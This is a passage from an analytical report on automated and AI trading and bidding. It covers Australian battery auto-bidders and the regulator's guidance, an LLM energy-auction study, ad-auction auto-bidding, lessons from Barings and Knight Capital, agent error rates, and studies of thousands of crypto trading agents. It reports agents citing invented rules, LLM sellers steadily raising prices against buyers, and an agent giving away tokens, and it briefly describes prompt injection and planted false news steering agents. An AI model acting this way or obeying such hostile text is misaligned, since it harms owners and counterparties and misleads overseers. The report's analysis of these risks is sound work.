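Tesla is more optimistic, and told the AER that bidding software can be instructed to articulate the "train of thought" behind a rebid. This is in tension with its statement in the same submission that auto-bidders are very different from large language models. An optimiser compares numbers and has no train of thought in words. A language model could write a rationale for the result, but we would need separate evidence that it matched the calculation.

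An accurate record of how a bid was calculated may not reveal its purpose. If one company owned both the battery and the gas plant in the earlier example, it could tell the auto-bidder to hold the battery back during the evening peak, so that the operator has to buy from more expensive plants and the gas plant earns a higher price. The reason given for the battery's bid might be a genuine change in the forecast, and the software might have followed its settings exactly, as recorded in the log. To find the motive, the regulator would have to look at why the company chose those settings and what else it owned.

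### The regulator's bulletin

On August 5, 2026, the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) published guidance on these systems, *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026). The AER found that auto-bidding now makes the "vast majority" of rebids by renewable and battery resources, but it did not give a percentage. The finding counts rebids, many of which never affect dispatch because a later rebid replaces them, so it does not mean that software sets most electricity prices.

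The AER sees benefits in auto-bidding but warns that, without safeguards, it increases the risk of breaking the market's rules and could produce undesirable market outcomes. It singles out systems that send bids straight to the operator before the seller can verify or adjust them. The March consultation paper applied this warning to outside suppliers, and the August version also covers software that sellers build themselves. The wider scope makes sense because an unchecked bid is no safer when the seller's own staff wrote the software.

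The AER expects sellers to oversee their auto-bidders and have processes for managing the risks. Before hiring a supplier, a seller should understand how the product works and how it will comply with the rules. The seller should be able to adapt the software to its plant, check it regularly, track updates and have a fallback if it fails. Bids made through a supplier should also reflect each client's own equipment, constraints and commercial aims, because competitors that coordinate their bids may break cartel law.

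A person may be able to adjust any bid without reviewing every one. A trader with a few minutes between intervals could check a handful of unusual rebids but not hundreds of routine ones across several batteries. In practice, the AER's expectation is closer to supervision with the power to step in than to approval of each trade.

The AER suggests that sellers record the instructions the program relied on, the triggers for the rebid and their thresholds. It would accept automatic logs as the required record if they capture the inputs, decision logic and outputs of each decision. A decision would be much easier to rerun from such a log than from a 500-character reason. But the bulletin has no legal force, and its suggestions on records will not bind sellers unless the AER amends its Guideline.

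### The dispute over disclosure and certification

The AER had considered going further. In March 2026 it proposed adding "AB" to the category code of every rebid made by an auto-bidder, so a rebid based on a new forecast would carry the code A-AB. It also asked for views on requiring sellers to certify, test, govern and record each auto-bidding or AI model, recertify it after material changes, and be able to suspend, limit or amend it at any time.

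EnergyAustralia supported the code as proportionate and easy to implement, as long as sellers did not have to publish their bidding logic. The suppliers opposed it, as did Neoen, a renewable energy company that operates over 1.5 gigawatts of storage in Australia. Tesla argued that the number and type of rebids already show which ones come from auto-bidders, and that regulators should judge a bid by whether it complies with the rules. Neoen argued in *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) that bids cannot be cleanly divided into manual and automated, because a trader may choose the price while software fills in the technical details, or software may plan the whole bid within a trader's limits. Fluence predicted that many sellers would label everything AB.

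Fluence is probably right about batteries. If software makes the vast majority of their rebids, a code that marks automation will appear on nearly all of them and do little to help choose which to investigate. A code for rebids in which a person overrode the software would mark fewer rebids and give more information about each. Neoen's problem of mixed bids would remain, although "a trader changed this bid by hand" is easier to define than "a computer was involved".

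The companies objected even more strongly to certification. Tesla argued that it would require modelling every market outcome, which no participant has the computing power to do, and that waiting for approval could delay bug fixes. It preferred a "trust but verify" approach and said developers already run tests whenever they add code. Fluence called certification cumbersome and expensive. Tesla's first argument assumes a very demanding standard, since a certifier could test a sample of difficult scenarios, as engineers do for many other products. The concern about bug fixes is more serious, because the AER did not define which changes are material and would therefore require a seller to get a new certificate.

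Neoen was particularly worried about the duty to be able to suspend a model, because it considers the tools essential for running a portfolio across several markets. As worded in the consultation paper, though, the proposal would have given that ability to the seller. A company that cannot operate without its auto-bidder arguably has more reason to plan for having to switch it off. Neoen did share one of the AER's concerns, that the market could suffer if a large share of batteries relied on the same outside software without proper separation between clients.

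The suppliers also disagreed about whether to limit the number of rebids. Tesla suggested allowing one automated rebid per interval, with any further ones made by hand to correct errors. Fluence and Neoen opposed such limits because a fault or late data can require a second rebid within five minutes. All three considered frequent rebidding a normal result of running batteries, and Fluence complained that the AER had not explained what risk the volume of rebids posed.

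Energy ministers had asked the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, to study algorithmic bidding, and AFMA wanted the AER to wait until that study was complete before issuing new guidance. AFMA also objected to holding software suppliers liable for their customers' bids.

The most fundamental criticism came from the Justice and Equity Centre, a legal and policy centre that advocates for consumers. In *Updates to the AER’s Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), it argued that regulators cannot distinguish a legitimate rebid from one meant to push up prices, whether a person or a machine makes it. Part of the problem is that the rules apply to bids one at a time, so they miss cases like the company with a battery and a gas plant. Labelling automated rebids would not help with this. The centre considered the proposed duties too vague to enforce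 and feared they would give the impression of regulation without the substance. It wanted new powers to examine market concentration and companies' whole portfolios.

RenewEconomy's *Charge, Discharge, Dominate*, a commentary on significant rebids, lends some support to the centre's concern about batteries. It argues that both established companies and newer entrants increasingly use batteries to influence prices, and notes that using market power this way is legal in the NEM if the companies do not collude. Better records of each rebid would expose some false reasons for rebidding, but they would not stop a company from openly and lawfully holding back supply.

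The AER postponed the whole revision of its Guideline for an unrelated reason, a proposed pause in a reform that would bring small resources such as household batteries into the auction. It then issued the August bulletin separately, without the AB code or the certification duties. The AER plans to reopen the consultation and consider the existing submissions, so the code and the duties could return. The AER could also return to its concern that algorithms might come to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners, a possibility the AEMC has examined.

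### What human traders add

Fluence told the AER that human traders are behind every bid, with at least one on shift at all hours. It said customers choose the price bands, set limits on risk and battery use, and can enter a bid by hand, including the price, quantity and reason. It also said no two customers use Mosaic in the same way. These are a vendor's claims, made in a submission opposing new rules, and they don't show how often the trader on shift changes anything.

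Fluence offers one piece of evidence that outsiders could check. It reports that on several days of very high prices in June 2025, many batteries rebid less often than usual and used an unusually narrow range of price bands. Fluence takes this as a sign that traders had stepped in. That is plausible, but an owner could also have programmed the software in advance to behave differently on such days. Fluence also says that a bid dictated by a person can be indistinguishable from an automated one, so public bid data alone may not show whether traders intervened.

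Another vendor, Ascend Analytics, makes a more limited claim for human judgment. Its *How Should BESS Operators Configure Bidding Strategies to Maximize Revenue?* uses US data from January 2025 to March 2026 to argue that automation works without human direction on roughly 90% of market days, when demand left over after wind and solar is moderate and price forecasts are accurate. It considers human intervention for the other 10%. This division makes sense because a forecasting model has few past examples of extreme days to learn from. But a battery can earn a large part of its yearly revenue on those days, so human intervention may affect much more than 10% of the money.

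A human may also be too slow on those days. A supplier of bidding software says in an Energy-Storage.news report on a price spike in New South Wales that some events leave human traders little time to respond. Prices reached the market's cap within single five-minute intervals, and some algorithms missed the opportunity too. People are probably more useful before a spike, when they can decide how much energy to hold back, than during it.

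South Australia's prices on July 30, 2024, show how difficult that decision can be. WattClarity's *With the benefit of hindsight* counts 32 intervals above $1,000 per MWh between 5:10 pm and 8:50 pm. They total 2 hours and 40 minutes, so a battery that can run at full power for two hours could not have sold at full power in all of them. A trader or an auto-bidder had to choose which high prices to skip without knowing which would be the highest. AFMA's members noted in 2026 that experience of how auto-bidders behave when the market is under stress was still limited.

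Earnings vary widely between batteries. Modo Energy's *NEM battery bidding* (2026) found that, from January to April 2026, the top battery in each region captured 1.4 to 3 times the bottom battery's share of available revenue. The analysis attributes much of this gap to bidding strategy, which depends on the owner's contracts, other assets and appetite for risk. A battery that earns little may therefore be doing what its owner wants, such as saving energy to protect the owner against rare price spikes. The figures don't separate the trader's contribution from the software's.

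A better test would compare the actual bids with those the same software would have made without human changes. In a series on WattClarity's *automated bidding* page, Jorn Baayen of PortfolioEnergy describes a similar test, running a deliberately naive open-source bidder alongside six operating batteries. Comparing a battery with this simple benchmark can show how much its full trading operation adds. Owners who keep logs could make the direct comparison by rerunning their own auto-bidder without the traders' overrides.

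### Language models as energy bidders

Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026), in *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, used a language model to bid in a simulated local market where households with solar panels sell surplus power to their neighbours. Ten buyers and ten sellers traded over 100 daily rounds, with supply equal to demand. Buyers could always get power from the grid for 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and sellers could always sell to it for 10 cents, so any price in between benefited both sides.

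In each round, the auction ranked buyers from the highest bid and sellers from the lowest ask, and matched them in order until the next bid was below the next ask. Every matched pair traded at the same price, halfway between the last matched bid and the last matched ask. The model, GPT-5-mini, received its role, the two grid prices, the type of auction, and its bids and rewards from the last ten rounds. It had to maximise its gains over future rounds and reply with a bid and a short explanation.

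The researchers compared it with random bidding and with a simple learning algorithm that usually repeats the price with the best average reward so far and occasionally tries another at random. For about the first 40 rounds, the language-model agents traded considerably more energy than the learning algorithm, because they bid sensibly from the start while it was still trying out bad prices. After that, the two traded similar amounts.

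Lotfi and colleagues then raised both grid prices by 7 cents in a market where a third of the agents used each method. The language model did about as well as before, while the learning algorithm fell behind even random bidding. This shows that the model can use new information without retraining, but the comparison favoured it. Its prompt contained the new grid prices, and the random bidders also drew their bids from the new range, whereas the learning algorithm still tended to bid prices that had worked under the old ones. A version that learned where to bid within the range, such as halfway between the two grid prices, might have adapted just as quickly.

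The result was more troubling when every household used the language model. The price rose from about 14 cents to 18 cents over the 100 rounds and was still rising at the end, although the theoretical equilibrium was 15 cents. This increase cut a buyer's savings compared with the grid from 6 cents per unit to 2 and raised a seller's gain from 4 cents to 8. The amount of energy traded stayed high, so the sellers' extra gains came from the buyers.

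The researchers explain that sellers saw their past asks succeed and kept asking for a little more, while buyers accepted because buying from the grid would cost 20 cents. This explains why buyers accepted higher prices, but not why prices rose rather than fell. The sellers' alternative was only 10 cents, so buyers could have pushed the price down in the same way. The model may have approached the two roles differently, perhaps bidding more cautiously as a buyer. Tests with other models and prompts would help to find out.

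A household would find the result hard to notice, because its agent would pay less than the grid price on every trade and could give a sensible reason for each bid. The household would see that its deal was getting steadily worse only if it compared what it paid with other buyers' prices or with earlier prices.

### Advertising: the platform bids for the advertiser

When someone opens a web page or searches for a product, an auction often decides which advertisement appears. Each chance to show someone an advertisement is an impression. An advertiser cannot bid on millions of impressions by hand, so it gives the advertising platform a goal, and the platform's auto-bidder sets the bids. A common goal is a target return on spending. A target of 4 means at least $4 of sales for every $1 the advertiser spends.

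The auto-bidder estimates the value of each impression. If a viewer has a 2% chance of making a $100 purchase, the impression is worth $2 in expected sales. The auto-bidder then converts values into bids. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, the best rule is to multiply every value by the same number.

To see why, let v be the value of an impression, p the highest competing bid and T the target return. The auto-bidder wants to win the set of impressions with the most total value, on condition that total value is at least T times total spending. Winning an impression adds v to the total value and changes the room left under the target by v − T × p. If λ (lambda) is how much extra value the auto-bidder could get from one more unit of room, the impression is worth winning when

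v + λ × (v − T × p) ≥ 0, or equivalently p ≤ v × (1 + λ) / (λ × T)

λ and T are the same for every impression, so the fraction (1 + λ) / (λ × T), called α (alpha), is too. The auto-bidder should win whenever the competing bid is below α × v. In a second-price auction it can do this by bidding α × v, because its own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. A limit on the total budget lowers α but doesn't change the rule. With many small impressions, rounding hardly matters.

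Three impressions are enough to show the rule at work with a target of 4:

| Impression | Value | Highest competing bid | Bid with α = 0.4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | $0.20 | $0.80 | Win, pay $0.20 |
| B | $2 | $0.60 | $0.80 | Win, pay $0.60 |
| C | $1 | $0.50 | $0.40 | Lose |

The advertiser gets $4 of expected sales for $0.80, a return of 5. Winning C as well would lower the return to about 3.8, below the target. Impression B returns only 3.3, but the cheap impression A raises the average. An advertiser who sees an average return of 5 may not realise that some of the money bought impressions that missed the target. A larger budget could buy more impressions like B than like A.

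The auto-bidder does not know the competing bids in advance, so as results come in it raises α when the return is above target and lowers it when the return is below. The rule also depends on the type of auction. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bid, bidding α × v would often mean paying more than necessary, so the auto-bidder has to estimate how far it can lower each bid and still win. Google moved its main exchange for display advertising to first-price auctions in 2019. Errors in the value estimates also carry through to the bids, because each bid is calculated from an estimate.

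In Google Ads, one of the largest platforms, the advertiser sets the target return and the budget, supplies the advertisements and tells Google how much each type of sale is worth. Google then sets the bids. The advertiser can see its spending, recorded sales, average return and average cost per click, and for some campaigns a list of the signals, such as device or time of day, that most influenced the bidding. It does not see the bid in each auction, the estimated value behind it or the multiplier. Advertisers using Performance Max, a type of campaign that spreads one budget across Google's search results, YouTube and other services, could see little about where their money went until Google added a breakdown by channel in 2025.

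An advertiser has less information to check than the owner of a battery in Australia. No rule requires a reason for each change of bid, and the platform often estimates what showing an advertisement is worth, places the bid, runs the auction and counts the resulting sales. The platform also earns more when advertisers spend more. The return it reports can include sales that would have happened anyway. An advertiser can test for this by withholding the advertisements from a random group of people or regions and comparing sales. This measures the effect of the advertising without access to the bids.

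## What oversight is lost when one agent does every step?

Most trading firms divide the work on each investment among several people, so someone else checks each person's work before the money moves or soon afterwards. An agent that runs the whole process removes most of those checks.

### How a trading firm divides the work

Small firms combine some of these jobs, but a typical investment fund has all six.

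| Role | Job | Errors this person is well placed to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Studies companies and markets, and recommends investments | Wrong data, unreliable news |
| Portfolio manager | Decides what to buy and how much | Weak arguments, ideas that repeat a risk the fund already has |
| Trader | Places the orders | Mistyped quantities, old prices, orders too large for the market |
| Risk officer | Measures total exposure and enforces limits | Positions that are acceptable one by one but too risky together |
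| Settlement staff | Exchange cash and assets, and compare the firm's records with outside ones | Missing, duplicate or unauthorised trades |
| Compliance officer | Checks trades against the law and the client's rules | Banned investments, signs of market manipulation |

The handovers work because these people have different information and incentives. A trader whose bonus depends on profits may be more willing to accept a risky position than a risk officer whose pay does not. Settlement staff receive confirmations from the exchange, so they do not have to take the trader's word for the purchase.

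This arrangement is called separation of duties. The most important division is between the front office, which trades, and the back office, which confirms the trades and keeps the records. A person who controls both can make a bad trade and then hide it.

At Barings, a London bank more than 230 years old that collapsed in February 1995, Nick Leeson was general manager and head trader of the Singapore futures business and also ran its back office. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), he was allowed only to make low-risk trades that profited from price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. For two and a half years he also made large unauthorised bets on Japanese shares and bonds, put the losses in secret accounts and altered the records.

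The losses passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, according to the Chancellor's statement in Hansard (1995), the official record of the UK Parliament. They had reached £827 million when the bank collapsed, and closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million. The bank's recorded capital was about £350 million, so it might have survived if someone had found the losses two months earlier.

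Several people at Barings had the chance to stop Leeson. Managers in London sent money to Singapore without matching the requests to any known trades, and did not ask how a low-risk business was making such high profits. In 1994 internal auditors recommended taking the back office away from Leeson, but the bank did not do it.

An agent that runs the whole workflow recombines the roles of analyst, portfolio manager, trader and risk officer, and it also writes the explanation of what it did. But it does not usually control settlement. The broker or exchange keeps its own record of the account, so an owner who checks that record will see a loss even if the agent's summary omits it. An agent in an ordinary brokerage account could not hide losses for years as Leeson did.

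The owner mainly loses a second person's check before the trade. Suppose an analyst reports a company's debt as $40 million when it is really $400 million. A portfolio manager who knows the industry might find the figure odd and ask about it. An agent that makes the same mistake uses the figure in its next step and buys too many shares because the company looks safe. It then lists low debt among its reasons, so its explanation matches the trade even though both are wrong.

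### How small errors add up

Suppose a trade takes 20 steps, such as looking up a price, reading a report and calculating a position size, and the agent gets each step right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another, the chance of getting every step right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About one run in three therefore contains a mistake, even though each step looks reliable. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps an agent can take before its chance of a perfect run falls to a given level. If p is the chance of getting one step right, that chance falls to s after about ln(s) / ln(p) steps. At 98% accuracy per step, it falls to one half after 34 steps, and at 99% after 69. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can complete, so small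 improvements in a model can make a large difference.

The calculation depends on three doubtful assumptions: that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant, and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, tested agents on software engineering and other computer tasks. They found that a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. Some of this probably reflects differences between tasks, because a hard task produces many wrong steps in a row.

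Clustering changes the result only modestly. If an agent still gets 2% of its steps wrong on average, but is 12 times as likely to err right after a mistake as after a correct step, its error rate is about 1.6% after a correct step and 20% after a wrong one. The chance of 20 correct steps rises from 67% to 72%, because the same number of errors falls into fewer runs. An owner would therefore see fewer bad runs, but those runs would contain more errors on average.

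The error rate can also rise during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. Accuracy fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers inserted mistakes into the model's earlier answers. Using a larger model did not help. Models that reason before they answer largely avoided the problem. Most current agents use such models, so the effect may now be smaller.

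The evidence is harder to interpret for longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents fail at a constant rate, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, for example from 67% to 45%. Ord has since concluded that failure rates fall as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows why this is uncertain. Agents fail early on hard tasks, so the tasks still running later are mostly easy ones. The overall failure rate would then fall even if the rate did not fall within any single task.

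### Whether the agent catches its own mistakes

Rahman and colleagues found that agents recovered from their first mistake and completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that had a mistake. In 38.5% of those runs, the agent never noticed the mistake. If the same recovery rate applied to the 20-step trade, about 77% of runs would end well instead of 67%.

Whether agents recovered from mistakes depended on the task and the feedback it gave. Software engineering agents often missed their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because the program they were working on produced errors they could fix. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated survival game, also found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, such as trying to build on an invalid site, but struggled with long preparations when no error message prompted them.

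Trading gives clear feedback on some mistakes and almost none on others. The broker rejects an order if the agent tries to spend money it does not have, but nothing flags the error if the agent mistakes last year's accounts for this year's. The agent may even make a profit if the share price then rises for some other reason.

The evidence needed to correct a mistake is often available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to examine 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study looked only at failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent used such evidence to prevent one. Still, it shows that dividing a trading desk's roles among several AI agents does not guarantee that one will correct another.

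The same study found that mistakes typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. A person who approves each trade sees the last step, but the mistake may be in a report the agent read near the beginning.

Having another AI review the whole record afterwards may not solve the problem. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs, and even the best found it less than a third of the time. A much smaller model they had trained for this did better, so AI reviewers may become useful. Human annotators agreed fairly well on where the first mistake was, but few owners have time to read hundreds of steps.

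At a firm, the handovers also leave records, such as the analyst's note, the manager's approval and the trader's order, that later help show where something went wrong. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, an article from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, Ruppert warns that an agent's long chains of reasoning can make outcomes difficult to trace. Barton and colleagues write that a missed trade by one of their cryptocurrency agents might come from a confused model, contradictory instructions, an outdated note in memory or a safety check that correctly blocked the order. The owner sees the same missed trade in each case and needs the full log to tell which cause is the right one.

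### Knight Capital: 45 minutes and $460 million

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, is the standard example of automated trading that nobody stopped in time. Its software followed fixed rules and used no AI. The SEC, the US securities regulator, describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

| When | What happened |
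|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function |
| From July 27, 2012 | Knight installed new software in stages, and a technician missed one of eight servers |
| August 1, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, 97 of them before the market opened |
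| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened, and customer orders set off Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff looked for the cause and removed the new software from the seven correct servers, which made those run Power Peg too |

Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left the firm with about $3.5 billion of unintended purchases and about $3.15 billion of unintended sales. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC, 2013).

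Senior staff saw large positions building up soon after the market opened. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained shares collected, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders, so trading continued after the account passed it. The main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The people responsible for controlling risk could not work out what was happening as fast as the software was trading.

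A typical language-model agent is much slower than Knight's trading system. One that runs every 15 minutes would have run about three times while Knight lost $460 million. Its owner has longer to notice a problem but may not be watching, so a fault like Knight's could continue overnight or for weeks. The combined effect of many agents reacting at once could still be fast.

### Incidents involving AI agents

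In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away tokens with a market value of several hundred thousand dollars. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, the agent's creator, Nik Pash, gave it a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to turn that into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent, LOBSTAR, and gave the agent 5% of the supply. Soon after, a user on the social network X asked the agent for 4 SOL to pay for an uncle's medical treatment, and the agent sent that user all its LOBSTAR tokens.

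ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000, while the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives $441,000. The agent probably could not have sold the tokens for either amount, because selling so many at once would have pushed the price down. The recipient sold some of them for about $40,000, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026).

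The cause is also uncertain. The agent posted that it had meant to send $4, and observers suspected a misplaced decimal point or a fault in the payment software. A language model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence, and nobody has published a full log.

The agent was meant to make money by trading, but it could also give money away. At a trading firm, a trader normally cannot send the firm's assets to a stranger, because another department handles payments. An agent in DX Terminal Pro could not have made this mistake, because it could trade but not withdraw funds.

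Tests also reveal errors that might never make the news. Before the launch of Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues found that 57% of the agents' sell decisions cited rules that did not exist, such as "Rule A". In another test, the price of a token called DOGPANTS collapsed because the game was about to eliminate it. Agents took the fall as a sign of failure and placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holders were due compensation and could have been better off keeping the token.

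One detailed public case and some test results cannot show how often agents make costly mistakes. Lobstar Wilde attracted attention because it posted on social media and its transfer was visible on a public blockchain. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) notes that agents working from individual users' wallets are hard to observe because there is no shared fund to examine. A brokerage customer who loses $300 because an agent misread a report may never find out why. Most models lost money in public contests with real money, as Adoni (2026) reports in *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, but these results do not count as incidents because a trader can lose money without making a mistake.

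### False data and hostile text

An agent relies on prices, news and messages that other people produce, and some of those people may want to influence its trades. They might publish false information, such as a report that a small company has won a large contract. They might also write text that the model mistakes for an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. This can work because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the pages it reads as a single stream of text, and does not always distinguish between them.

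Even harmless details can change what an agent does. Barton and colleagues describe an experiment in which models were given reconstructed market data with the token names swapped, using 383 names over 18,560 model calls. The models picked tokens named after animals more often than others. In another test, moving one sentence about fees from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first raised the share of agents' explanations that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%. Nobody was trying to mislead the models, but the results suggest that someone who controls part of what an agent reads could influence its trades without giving it an obvious command.

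An agent's trades look like the owner's own. In Alger (2026), *Risks of Robinhood Using AI Agents to Trade, Make Purchases*, Justin Fier of the security company Darktrace explains that agents act through access the user has already granted. The order comes from the right account through an approved connection and may be within every limit. The broker has no obvious reason to block it, and investigators may struggle to tell whether the owner, the agent or an intruder was behind it.

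The agent's rationale may not reveal the mistake, even if it is honest. An agent that believed the false report about the contract will give the contract as its reason for buying. An analyst could believe the same report, but at a firm the portfolio manager might ask where it came from before approving the purchase.

### People make mistakes too

These arguments could give human trading desks too much credit. At Knight, a technician missed a server, staff did not act on 97 emails, and their attempted repair made the fault worse. An automatic comparison of the eight servers would probably have caught the missed server before the market opened. Software can also run the same check on every order at any hour, while people get tired and skip steps.

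Software is particularly good at checks with a definite answer. In an internal evaluation by Barton and colleagues, a model from May 2025 built a correct cryptocurrency trade 87% of the time, and a model from March 2026 did so 96% of the time. Clearer prompts and software checks raised accuracy to 99.9%. If errors were independent, an agent would build 20 trades in a row correctly 44% of the time at 96% accuracy and 98% of the time at 99.9%. Prompt changes also cut the share of sell decisions that cited invented rules from 57% to 3%.

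These improvements concern whether the agent builds the trade properly and follows real rules, not whether the trade is a good idea. Barton and colleagues compared their later agents with human traders on the same exchange. The agents made money on 41% of completed trades and the humans on 50%, but the human sample came from a leaderboard and may have favoured successful traders.

How much oversight an owner loses also depends on what they had before. Someone who trades shares on a phone already does the work of analyst, manager and trader alone, with no risk officer or settlement staff. For them, an agent that checks every position each hour may add some oversight, although it removes the moment of hesitation before pressing "buy". A bank that replaced a whole desk with one agent would lose checks it has now. It could keep some of them by leaving the risk limits and settlement records with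 people, or with software that the agent cannot change.

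## What did thousands of trading agents do when left to run?

The most detailed public record of trading agents comes from DX Research Group's two systems, DX Terminal Pro and DXAP. In a September 2026 study, Barton and colleagues traced what roughly 4,000 agents bought, how much leverage they used and how their trades ended. Most of the agents lost money. Their trades depended heavily on settings that owners chose in advance and on which coins the software displayed.

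### The two systems

| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period studied | February 26 to March 18, 2026 | June 8 to August 15, 2026 |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599 in total, 91 to 117 active at a time |
| Money | Real ether | Mostly paper accounts starting at $10,000 |
| Market | 12 new memecoins | About 100 perpetuals, with leverage |
| Fee | 2.3% per trade | 5.5 bp per side at the end of the period |
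| Activity | About 300,000 blockchain actions | 14,596 filled orders |

Memecoins are cryptocurrencies that get their value from jokes and attention, with no business behind them. In Terminal Pro, owners could write strategies, change settings, pause the agent and withdraw unspent ether, but only the agents could choose trades. Every few days the game eliminated the coin with the lowest total value. The company, DXRG, said in a launch press release (2026) that over 1,500 people had already put in more than $6.1 million.

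Only 16.2% of Terminal Pro accounts finished with a profit, and the median account kept about 49% of its money. The fee was one obstacle, because a coin had to rise about 4.8% for an agent to buy and sell it without a loss. Yet owners together withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. This share can be so much higher than the median because large accounts count for more in it and it includes ether that agents never spent. The agents also traded mainly with one another, so part of what the typical account lost went to a minority of winners.

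DXAP agents lost money too. Their closed trades from June 8 to July 26 lost $217,000, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. On July 12, no user was ahead.

These figures have several weaknesses. The researchers' main conclusion, that the operating layer matters more than the model, suits their employer, which built both systems. But they also retract three of their earlier findings, one of which came from a timestamp error. Most DXAP trades were simulated, without slippage or funding costs, so real accounts would probably have done worse. The real-money trades in DXAP came from 6 of 19 users. If those 19 were all the users, they created roughly 30 agents each, and the results reflect the ideas of very few people.

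The number of trades also overstates the amount of evidence, because all positions opened on the same day face the same market. Barton and colleagues therefore count each day as one observation when they calculate uncertainty. They found that treating each position as independent made their uncertainty ranges about 2.5 times too narrow.

### How settings shaped the trades

Each step up on DXAP's five-level risk slider went with an increase of 0.425 in leverage. Moving from the lowest setting to the highest would add only about 1.7, which is modest next to the median leverage of 5. Leverage depended more on which agent placed the trade. Differences between agents, including the effect of everything their owners set up, account for 60% of the variation. When owners named a leverage in their instructions, the agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean that the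 two orderings matched exactly). Neither market conditions nor recent gains and losses had a comparable effect.

So the slider alone did not determine leverage, but owners had largely set it before trading began. The agents mostly did not borrow less after a run of losses or in an unsettled market, though an owner might expect them to.

Terminal Pro's sliders had larger effects. Barton and colleagues report in their April 2026 paper that agents on the lowest activity setting traded on 2.8% of their turns, while those on the highest traded on 16.8%. The trade-size slider moved the typical purchase from about 2% of the available ether to about 95%. The sliders for holding period and diversification also shifted behavior in the intended direction, but their effects were weaker because other safety checks affected the same decisions.

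A slider can also have the opposite of its labelled effect. Before launch, the developers tried to pace the agents with a prompt that gave a minimum share of turns on which to hold back. The model treated these minimums as targets. As a result, agents on the highest activity setting traded on only 8.3% of turns, while those on the middle setting traded on 10.7%. The developers corrected the order by replacing the numbers with comparative wording. They were able to test thousands of replayed market situations, but an owner with one agent would have had little chance of noticing the reversal.

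The two systems also handled conflicts between sliders and written instructions differently. In DXAP, written instructions routinely overrode the frequency slider. In Terminal Pro, agents on the lowest activity setting whose owners insisted on frequent trading traded on 3.95% of turns, more than the 1.51% of comparable agents but far below the rate at the highest setting. The slider's continued influence is surprising because Terminal Pro's prompt ranked an owner's high-priority strategies above the sliders. Finding out which instruction agents follow therefore requires measuring their behavior.

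### What a top-three list changed

Agents opened 46.5% of all new DXAP positions in the nine "movers" shown in the prompt (the top three gainers, losers and most traded coins). That is about five times the 8.9% expected if they had picked at random from everything available.

That comparison does not show that the list caused the choices, because agents may prefer coins that are moving sharply and would then choose many of the same coins without a list. To separate the two explanations, Barton and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off.

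The third-biggest and fourth-biggest gainers have usually risen by similar amounts, but the list stops at the third. If agents were responding to the price rise alone, their purchases should decline smoothly down the ranking. A sudden drop between third and fourth place suggests that the list itself affects what they buy. The method estimates the trend on each side of the cut-off and measures the gap between the two at that point.

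Agents picked the third-ranked gainer 290 times and the fourth-ranked one 160 times, a ratio of 1.81. After adjusting for the gradual decline in picks with rank, the ratio is 1.75 (uncertainty range 1.49 to 2.06). The researchers found no meaningful difference in market conditions between coins just above and just below the cut-off between third and fourth place.

This is the strongest causal finding in the September study, because the position of the cut-off had nothing to do with the quality of the coins. The estimate of 1.75 may understate the effect of being displayed, since the fourth-biggest gainer can still appear among the most traded coins. The estimate applies only near the cut-off, so we can't use it to tell how often agents would have bought the top gainer without a list.

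The list strongly affected what agents bought but probably had little effect on their losses. The researchers estimated that between $0 and $17,000 was at stake in these redirected choices, depending on the assumptions, compared with total losses of $217,000.

### The same leverage in calm and wild markets

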